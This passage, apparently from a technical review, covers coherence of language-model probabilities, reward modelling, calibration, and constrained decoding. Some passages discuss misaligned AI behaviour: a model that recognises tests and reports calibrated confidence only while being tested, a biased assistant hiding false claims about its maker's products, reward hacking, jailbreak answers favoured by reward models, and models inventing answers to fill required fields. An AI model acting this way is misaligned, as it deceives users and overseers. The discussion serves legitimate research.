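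Jev's answers to the choice question always summed to 1, so Li and colleagues note that a calibration report on choice questions alone would have missed the excess. Dividing the yes/no answers by their total does not reconcile the two formats. For the same label, they differed by 0.091 before this correction and by 0.096 after it. Sending all ten questions in one request did not change the negation error. Softmax normalises across the options of a single question and does not constrain the answers to other questions in the same request.

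### Where the sum is forced and where it is free

Normalised probabilities can be less accurate than separate yes/no answers. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, tested 13 systems on problems with known probabilities, such as the colour of a token drawn from a bag of 12 red, 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow. On OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the probabilities from yes/no questions ("Is the drawn token red?") were off by 0.001 on average, and those from the four-way choice were off by 0.161. Over all the synthetic problems, decisions made by comparing the yes/no probabilities with a threshold were wrong 0.1% of the time. Decisions from the choice format were wrong 16.5% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a rule that ignores the text.

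Nothing required this model's probabilities from the four yes/no questions about a bag to sum to 1, but they did almost exactly. Zhou and colleagues then presented each colour as a separate two-way choice, such as "the token is red" against "the token is another colour". The two probabilities in each pair summed to 1 by construction, but the sum of the probabilities for the four colours differed from 1 by 1.76 on average.

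When a model's probabilities are not forced to sum to 1, their sum can reveal errors. Suppose a model gives the four colours probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 1.3. The true probabilities must sum to 1, so the four absolute errors add up to at least 0.3 and average at least 0.075. However, all four probabilities could be wrong and still sum to 1.

Dividing such answers by their total removes the visible sign of incoherence but has mixed effects on accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the original choice probabilities with normalised yes/no answers, the error on the bags fell for 10 of the 13 systems and rose for none. But on sentences that 100 people had labelled, the replacement made five of those ten systems worse, including gpt-6-luna. A developer who tested it only on problems with known answers would have adopted it for a task where it can reduce accuracy.

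Models' probabilities are often inconsistent across separate, related questions. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) ran 50 kinds of coherence test on 21 openly released models. Some tests negated a question with a stock phrase, for example by asking whether it was false that the answer was yes. The probabilities for the original and negated questions then came within 0.05 of summing to 1 in only 7% of cases, compared with 42% for natural negations. The best model scored 83.9 out of 100 for overall coherence, below the 89.4 scored by a dummy program that ignored its input and spread probability evenly over the options. The program's accuracy was 39.8%, the level of guessing. This is the degenerate solution that Pres and colleagues conceded.

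Softmax can make a broader option less probable than one of its parts. Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a developer merges B and C into "B or C". The merged option should receive a probability of 0.24 + 0.09, or about 0.33, which requires a score of log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31. But the model scores the merged wording afresh, and nothing ensures that it adds the probabilities of B and C. If it averages their scores, the merged option gets a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.18, less than the 0.24 that B had alone.

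Vision models do something close to this. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, asked a model where a guitar was in relation to a dog, and it gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When they merged "upper left" with "bottom right", the merged option got 0.31 and the model chose "center". Across 3,427 merged options, the merged option's probability averaged 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of its members' probabilities. On the smallest model, averaging the members' scores predicted the merged option better than adding them did.

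Further training on correct labels raised that model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6% but made it less coherent. The share of probability that would have to move for the regrouped answers to match the originals rose from 14.8% to 19.3%. The model now answered each question more confidently, but still treated each one separately. Noh and colleagues reduced the share to 5.8% and raised accuracy to 67.1% by training on regrouped questions, with targets that all came from one distribution over the original options. These targets linked the questions to each other, which the softmax does not do, but training does not guarantee coherence outside the examples.

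### One score for every answer

Preference learning uses the same formula in a way that does bind separate questions. To train a chatbot on human judgments, developers ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better. They fit a reward model to those choices, then use reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers with high rewards. The usual reward model follows Bradley and Terry (1952). It gives each answer A a single score r(A), and predicts that people will prefer A to B with probability

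P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

This is a softmax over two options, but the score of A is now the same in every comparison that includes A. If A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C, so the predicted preferences cannot be circular. The odds of A over C must also equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model must predict that A beats C about 84% of the time, even if people's answers give a different figure.

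People's choices need not fit. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two thirds, and the majorities form a cycle even though each individual's preferences are consistent. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its observed one. Each answer wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third against the other, an average of one half. The three fitted scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts a win rate of one half for every pair.

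A population that chose by tossing coins would produce the same reward model, so anyone who inspects only the scores will see indifference where there is strong, structured disagreement. The discrepancy of one sixth on each pair appears only in the original comparisons.

### Disagreement inside the average

Circular preferences are a special case of a broader problem that *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they followed. The paper proves that when comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the others.

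Borda count ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Using invented numbers, suppose mentioning the grants makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grants, so the reward model learns to leave them out. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

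Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that A beats B with probability

Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A wide spread marks an answer on which hidden context probably matters. For a whole dataset, r² measures how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains, and 1 − r² is the share due to hidden context.

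They tested the method on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the researchers withheld the criterion used for each pair. When they used means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The method had detected an unlabelled conflict, although a low r² doesn't identify the cause.

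The conflict affected safety. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For each jailbreak, they paired a safe answer with a harmful one and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
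| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical distribution, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, both, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse version ranks answers by the 1st percentile of their range of scores, so an answer that is very good by one standard and very bad by another ranks low. This cut the preference for harmful answers by nearly half compared with the ordinary combined model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. Learning a distribution without using its spread slightly increased the preference for harmful answers, so the benefit came from acting on the disagreement that the single score had averaged away. These are tests of reward models from 2023, and the researchers did not train chatbots on them.

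*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a probabilistic reward model and proves that it reduces to Bradley–Terry under particular assumptions about the distributions.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A spread of scores allows circular preferences in the categorical version but not in the version with means and standard deviations. In the latter, A beats B more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher, so the predicted majorities follow the order of the means. Categorical scores can form a circle for the same reason that some sets of dice have no best die. If die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine.

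Whether reward models need to be able to represent circular preferences depends partly on how common real ones are. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites several experiments that found them in people's choices, along with work disputing how often they occur. If an apparent circle is just noise from a small sample, a model that can't represent it may predict new choices better than one that can.

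*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces the general preference model, which represents each answer as a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a score s(A, B) for each pair. The formula ensures that s(A, B) = −s(B, A), and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. In two dimensions, s(A, B) can be the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. If the three answers from the earlier example are at 0°, 120° and 240°, each with a length of 0.894, then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) all equal 0.894² × 0.866 = 0.69, which the logistic function converts to two thirds. The model reproduces all three majorities exactly, whereas a single score per answer can get at most two right.

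Two 2026 papers build on this model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* separates preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a part that forms cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* trains a language model against preferences of this kind. Because a cycle has no best answer, the paper treats training as a game between two players in which one's gain is the other's loss. In the example of three groups, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, since any fixed answer loses to another by two to one. The method also includes a monitor that adjusts training to suppress reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure.

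Even these models have one form of coherence built in. Because s(A, B) is always the negative of s(B, A), the predicted probabilities of the two outcomes sum to 1 in either order of presentation. An annotator who tends to pick the first answer would violate that rule, and the fitted model could not represent the habit. To detect it, a developer has to keep the raw choices and record which answer came first.

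## Calibration: trained in, corrected afterwards or measured

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its claims are true, so that, for example, 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true. Softmax can make probabilities sum to 1, but no formula can guarantee calibration, because it depends on the world as well as on the model. Developers measure calibration by comparing stated probabilities with known answers. They can also use such answers to correct a finished model's probabilities or to train the model to state better ones.

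### Errors that cancel

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, the tester finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

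Suppose a model answers 800 yes/no questions, half on medicine and half on law, and only ever states a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6.

| Stated confidence | Correct, all questions | Correct, medicine | Correct, law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 of 400 (0.90) | 196 of 200 (0.98) | 164 of 200 (0.82) |
| 0.6 | 240 of 400 (0.60) | 160 of 200 (0.80) | 80 of 200 (0.40) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The model looks perfectly calibrated over all 800 questions because its errors on law and medicine cancel. It is overconfident on law, with an ECE of 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14, and underconfident on medicine by the same amount.

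Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, test calibration on an extreme subgroup, the answers that a model got wrong, where any confidence above 0 is too high. Nobody could pass that test without already knowing the answers, so a fair subgroup is one that a tester can pick out from the questions alone.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues proposed in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, as legal questions and questions in Spanish do. For each group and each stated confidence, the share of correct answers must match the confidence to within a small tolerance. Developers can achieve this by patching, which means finding a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, moving those predictions to the observed share, and searching again. For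 example, if answers given with 0.6 confidence are correct 40% of the time in law and 80% of the time in medicine, developers would change the confidence to 0.4 for law and 0.8 for medicine. Each patch lowers the mean squared error, so the process must end.

Multicalibration's guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, and each group needs enough labelled examples at each confidence level to distinguish a real gap between confidence and accuracy from chance. The guarantee can also fail when users start asking different kinds of questions. It doesn't require the model's answers to different questions to be consistent, so a multicalibrated model can still assign a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation.

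### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) popularised after finding that the neural classifiers of the time were overconfident. The developer leaves the model's parameters unchanged and divides every score by one number, the temperature, before softmax. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the highest overall probability to the correct answers on labelled examples not used in training. For example, if the scores of two options differ by 3, the leading option gets a probability of 0.95. If such answers are right only 73% of the time, a temperature of 3 reduces the difference to 1 and the probability to 0.73.

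Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps the options in the same order, so the model's top answer to each question stays the same. A single temperature can't fix the law and medicine example, because it turns every 0.6 into the same new number. It also doesn't make the answers to separate questions consistent. With a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation become 0.60 and 0.55. Their sum falls from 1.3 to 1.15, but only because both probabilities have moved towards 0.5.

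Temperature scaling needs labelled examples. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use incoherence instead. They start from the observation that a model may be suggestible about subjects it knows little about. If it has never encountered the actor Kang Ji-hwan, it might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method has five steps:

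1. The model answers a question and proposes several rival answers.
2. The model states its confidence in each answer in a separate prompt.
3. A smaller language model compares the answers, and a program gives less weight to rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer.
4. The program divides the confidence in the main answer by the weighted total for all the answers, unless the total is below 1.
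5. The program averages the result with the share of freshly sampled answers that agree with the main one.

Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to its main answer, and 0.7 and 0.4 to two incompatible alternatives. Dividing 0.9 by the total of 2.0 gives a normalised confidence of 0.45. If three of five fresh samples agree with the main answer, the final confidence is the average of 0.45 and 0.60, or about 0.53.

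On the trivia questions that Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave to Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.240 for the raw confidence to 0.171 after normalisation and 0.097 after averaging with the samples. For GPT-4.1 on a harder set of factual questions, the three figures were 0.547, 0.164 and 0.089. Without the weighting in the third step, normalisation raised Qwen3-8B's ECE to 0.358, because the program counted overlapping answers as competing alternatives.

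Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change which answers look most reliable, since each question has its own total. Changing the ranking doesn't always help. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only GPT-4.1's written output, without token probabilities, the full method had a lower ECE than counting agreement among samples (0.161 against 0.220). But it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 75% for counting agreement.

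Each candidate answer needs a separate prompt because a model that sees them all together can make its numbers sum to 1 by simple arithmetic, which would hide its suggestibility. Across 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence tended to be higher on the questions it got wrong. A high total is therefore a warning of a possible error, and users miss it if the developer shows them only the normalised figure. When the model firmly holds a misconception, it rejects the rival answers, so the total stays near 1 and gives no warning, and the false answer keeps its high confidence.

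### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often teach language models to reason through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average and an admission of ignorance earns nothing, so the reward encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the squared gap between q and the result, which is the Brier score for that answer. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

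reward = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating p as its confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

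Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The choice of penalty also matters. If the developer replaces the squared gap with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, the 60% answer gets a reward of about −0.07 even with the right confidence, which is less than the 0 the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

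Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They left out one or both paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
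|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row, with 63% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, is what we would expect from a model that always claims to be certain. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced ECE on the training task because the answers improved, not because the model became more cautious. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

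The calibration reward lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point and reduced ECE to 0.03. Always stating a confidence of 0.62 would also have brought ECE close to 0, so a low ECE does not show that the model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The model trained with the calibration reward gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, whereas the model trained on correctness alone was at chance. Its Brier score with the calibration reward was 0.21, a modest improvement on the 0.24 from always stating 0.62.

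Most of the gain came from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on the training task fell only to 0.34. The calibration-trained model achieved 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. In a separate mathematics experiment, they first showed the model 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This lowered ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy there dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and also draws on the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

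Training on human preferences can reduce calibration error while making confidence less useful for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that had received additional training on human preferences, and measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers. Root-mean-square calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 59% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

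### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, to measure guessing. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

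Other leading models guess far more. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the page, 68%, but a net score of only 46. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it failed to answer correctly. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, was right about 59% of the time and wrong about 5% of the time. It declined to answer the rest or answered them only in part.

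Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, because it scores a wrong answer the same as a refusal. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy. The tendency to guess can change quickly between releases. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

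A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. The test records whether a model answers, not its stated confidence, and a model that answered no questions would have a rate of 0%.

### Calibration without coherence

Matta and colleagues tested whether calibrated confidence is also coherent. They compared two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?", with the second step alone, "Where was Steven Spielberg born?". Answering the two-step question correctly requires knowing who directed *Jaws* as well as where he was born, so a coherent model can't be more confident about it than about the second step alone. They measured the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking in two ways, by asking it for a number and by sampling 16 answers to count how many agreed.

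| Measure of confidence | Calibration error (root mean square) | More confident about the harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.778 | 4.9% of questions |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 31.0% of questions |

The better-calibrated measure broke the rule more often, although some of the 31% must be due to chance, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate. The stated confidences mostly followed the rule because nearly all of them were close to 1. But they badly broke another rule, that the confidences in different answers to the same question should sum to 1. The sum was off by about 5 on average, as it would be if a model were almost certain of each of six rival answers.

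Matta and colleagues conclude that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. Telling Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average violation of the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144. Under that rule, confidence in a two-step answer equals confidence in the first step times confidence in the second given the first. But the model's confidence still varied by 0.488 between paraphrases of a question, down from 0.498. In the comparison of the two Llama-3.1-70B versions, violations of the product rule grew by 15% while calibration error fell. These tests used only 200 questions per task, but they show that better calibration doesn't reliably come with better coherence.

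Some errors are both incoherent and miscalibrated, such as Jev's tendency to overrate single labels. Li and colleagues could detect it without an answer key because exactly one label applied to each item. Averaging can hide other inconsistencies. In the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote out, excesses and shortfalls on negation pairs partly cancelled, so the net excess was 0.054 even though the average error was 0.122.

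Training could push a model towards coherence if it scored related claims together. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error by 0.045 whether the claim is true or false. Damani and colleagues instead used a reward that scores one answer at a time. After training, the model's confidences in rival answers summed to about 1 on the training task. On other datasets the sums still exceeded 1, though by less than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model could be highly confident in contradictory answers.

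### Calibrated answers from a misaligned model

Calibration training can make a model's ignorance easier to see, because low stated confidence becomes a useful warning. Deception is harder to expose this way. Pres and colleagues treat calibration as a form of self-description, in which a model's stated confidence should match its own record of correct answers. But a tester needs an answer key to establish that record, and developers often lack one where misalignment worries them most, such as when they ask a model whether a large program contains a hidden flaw.

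Even with an answer key, calibration does not constrain which answers are wrong. Suppose a shopping assistant makes 1,000 claims with a confidence of 0.9, and 900 are true. Its ECE is 0, but the 100 false claims could include all 50 that it made about its maker's products. A multicalibration test would reveal the bias, but only if the tester thought to group those 50 claims together and knew which were true.

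A calibration reward also depends on the accuracy of the answer key. A model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to match the key and stating the probability of a match. If the key repeats a popular error, a model gets more reward for repeating it with confidence, which is another case of the human simulator problem.

Good calibration on a test is also weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. A model that recognised tests could state accurate confidences during them and overstate them at other times. Matta, Damani, Wang and their colleagues did not test models trained to deceive, so we can't tell from their experiments how often calibration checks would catch one. Even without deception, the calibration-trained model's expected calibration error rose from 0.03 on its training task to 0.21 on other datasets.

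## Constrained decoding: outputs that must fit a format

Software that reads a model's answers often needs them in a fixed format. For example, a program that files support tickets may expect JSON, a notation for named fields and their values, and can fail if one bracket is missing. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, but the output may still not match it. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would break the format.

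The developer first writes the rules as a grammar or a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may take. Before each token, a checking program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (this is called masking) and divides the remaining probabilities by their total. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this total the feasible mass, α. If the output so far is h, a permitted token x gets the probability

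q(x | h) = p(x | h) / α(h).

Suppose a field must contain "high" or "low", and the model gives 0.3 to "high", 0.1 to "low" and 0.6 to "unclear". Masking removes "unclear" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so "high" gets 0.75 and "low" gets 0.25. Real systems are harder to build than this example suggests because tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that one token may cover several symbols or only part of one.

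If the model finishes its output before reaching the length limit, the output is certain to fit the format. The rules don't ensure that "high" is the right value, or that the model wouldn't output "low" if the developer reworded the ticket.

### How masking changes the odds

Masking can also change which valid output the model is likely to produce. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are.

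| Start | Probability | Valid continuations | Probability of a valid output | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 100% | 0.100 | 92% | 10% |

The mask permits A at the first step because a valid continuation exists, even an unlikely one. After A, it forces the model into that 1%. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a similar example with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 must continue with 0s. Seventeen strings are valid. A model that assigns them all equal probability should write 00000 one time in 17, but under masking it does so half the time.

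Reddy and colleagues show that each masked step moves the model to the closest permitted distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But choosing the closest distribution at each step may not produce the closest permitted distribution over whole outputs. In the example of A and B, masking produces a distribution 6.0 bits from the model's own, while the correct shares of 8% and 92% are 3.2 bits away.

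Without the mask, 89.1% of the model's outputs would have been invalid, and the developer would have noticed. The mask makes every output valid, so the finished text doesn't show how poorly the format suited the model. If B is the right answer, the model is right 10% of the time with or without the mask, but the mask raises well-formed wrong answers from 0.9% of outputs to 90%.

### Correcting the distortion

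The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. This gives exactly the right shares, but in the example it takes about nine attempts per valid output, and a stricter format could take thousands.

Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that their method multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model's continuation will be valid. For A and B, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which are in the right proportion. Calculating these chances usually takes too much computation, so Park's algorithm starts with overestimates and lowers them as its samples run into dead ends. It can take thousands of samples to start converging. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also records dead ends, but it discards invalid samples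 instead of masking them, which keeps the distribution exact.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that writes several outputs in parallel. At each step, the method adds a token the mask allows to each output and multiplies that output's weight by the feasible mass. It then tends to drop low-weight outputs and copy high-weight ones. Of ten outputs in the example, about nine would start with A and end with a weight of 0.01, and one would start with B and keep a weight of 1. B would then hold 1/1.09 of the total weight, or 92%, which is the correct share.

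They tested the method with ten parallel outputs on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included writing database queries and stating the goal of a plan in a formal language.

| Method | Correct queries | Correct goals |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53.1% | 6.3% |
| Masking | 55.9% | 8.6% |
| Masking, with outputs weighted at the end | 59.7% | 8.3% |
| Full method | 62.0% | 41.9% |

The full method drops some outputs and copies others while generating them. It also checks their content, for example by simulating a plan to see whether it reaches the stated goal. Weighting alone helped only modestly, so Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort outputs less in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

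A developer can also train the model with the mask applied. *GrammarRL* (2026) rewards complete outputs that the model generates under the grammar's constraints, so the model can learn to avoid openings that lead to bad endings.

### Do formats harm reasoning?

The 2024 paper *Let Me Speak Freely?* started a long dispute by reporting that strict formats reduce reasoning performance by 10% to 30%. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), one cause is that a format may make the model fill in the answer before it has finished reasoning.

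*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why this matters. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation per token. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must solve the problem in one token. Under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, no such model can then always tell whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. A model that can write out its intermediate steps can solve this problem. The paper's method therefore lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the parts of the output that need it. This improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on tests of symbolic mathematics and logic.

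The software company dottxt objected that the 2024 paper's comparisons were unfair. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated two possible causes of the accuracy loss, the request for a format and the mask. On six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass recovered most of the loss.

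Three newer commercial models did no worse on average with the request. But one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, lost 59 points of accuracy on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, another notation for labelled fields. It filled answer fields with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar accepted because they were text in the right place.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that the loss of accuracy from a required format depends on how close the task is to the limit of the model's ability. On hard mathematics problems, asking for detailed JSON barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy (89.3% to 88.7%) but cut Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5%. Asking for equally detailed prose cut Haiku's only to 80.7%. Lee and colleagues found no such loss in Haiku, but Fan used only problems from the hardest level and a longer form, and Haiku often ran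 out of room before finishing. On competition problems, even the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven answers out of 133.

Reddy and colleagues also separate reasoning from formatting. In their method, the model writes a draft without the mask, then rewrites it in the required format with the mask applied. When they asked for the solution to 3(2x − 1) = 81 in JSON, ordinary masking produced 27, while drafting first produced the correct answer, 14. On school mathematics problems, drafting first raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%.

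Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that, with the same prompt and reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer that fits the format. At each step, masking divides that answer's probability by the total probability of the tokens the format allows, which is at most 1. In their experiments, masking also helped when the format ruled out wrong answers. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, limiting the answer to four letters raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%.

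This theorem is compatible with the distortion example, because masking doesn't lower the probability of B, which stays at 10%. A gains all the probability that the mask takes from invalid outputs. The theorem assumes that the reasoning is already fixed, so it doesn't cover a mask that shortens or redirects the reasoning.

### Answers the form leaves out

A required format can also have no field for the honest answer. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed models a social media post that listed 12,400 likes and 870 replies but included none of the replies, then asked what people were saying. Any specific description was therefore made up. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a sample reaction.

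| Model | Invented an answer in prose | In JSON with a way out | In JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Testing GPT-5.5's honesty only in prose would have missed the problem. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it broke the format all 40 times, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus did much the same in 39 of 53 trials. Both models could do this because Usman requested JSON in these trials without enforcing it with a mask, which would have blocked their refusals.

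The type of field mattered too. Usman also gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, the model invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a list. It never invented the customer's words, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that no quote was available.

Developers can give every required field an option to abstain. This worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but not for the smaller open models. When Usman used a mask that permitted "insufficient evidence", five of them still invented an answer in every trial. They never abstained on the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction, and abstained only 12 times on how controversial the post was. Developers therefore need to test each model with questions that have no answer, to check that it uses the option.

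### Recording what the mask removed

Developers can also record the feasible mass before the decoder rescales the probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.075 and "no" 0.020, rescaling turns them into 0.79 and 0.21, which hides that the model put more than 90% of its probability on other responses.

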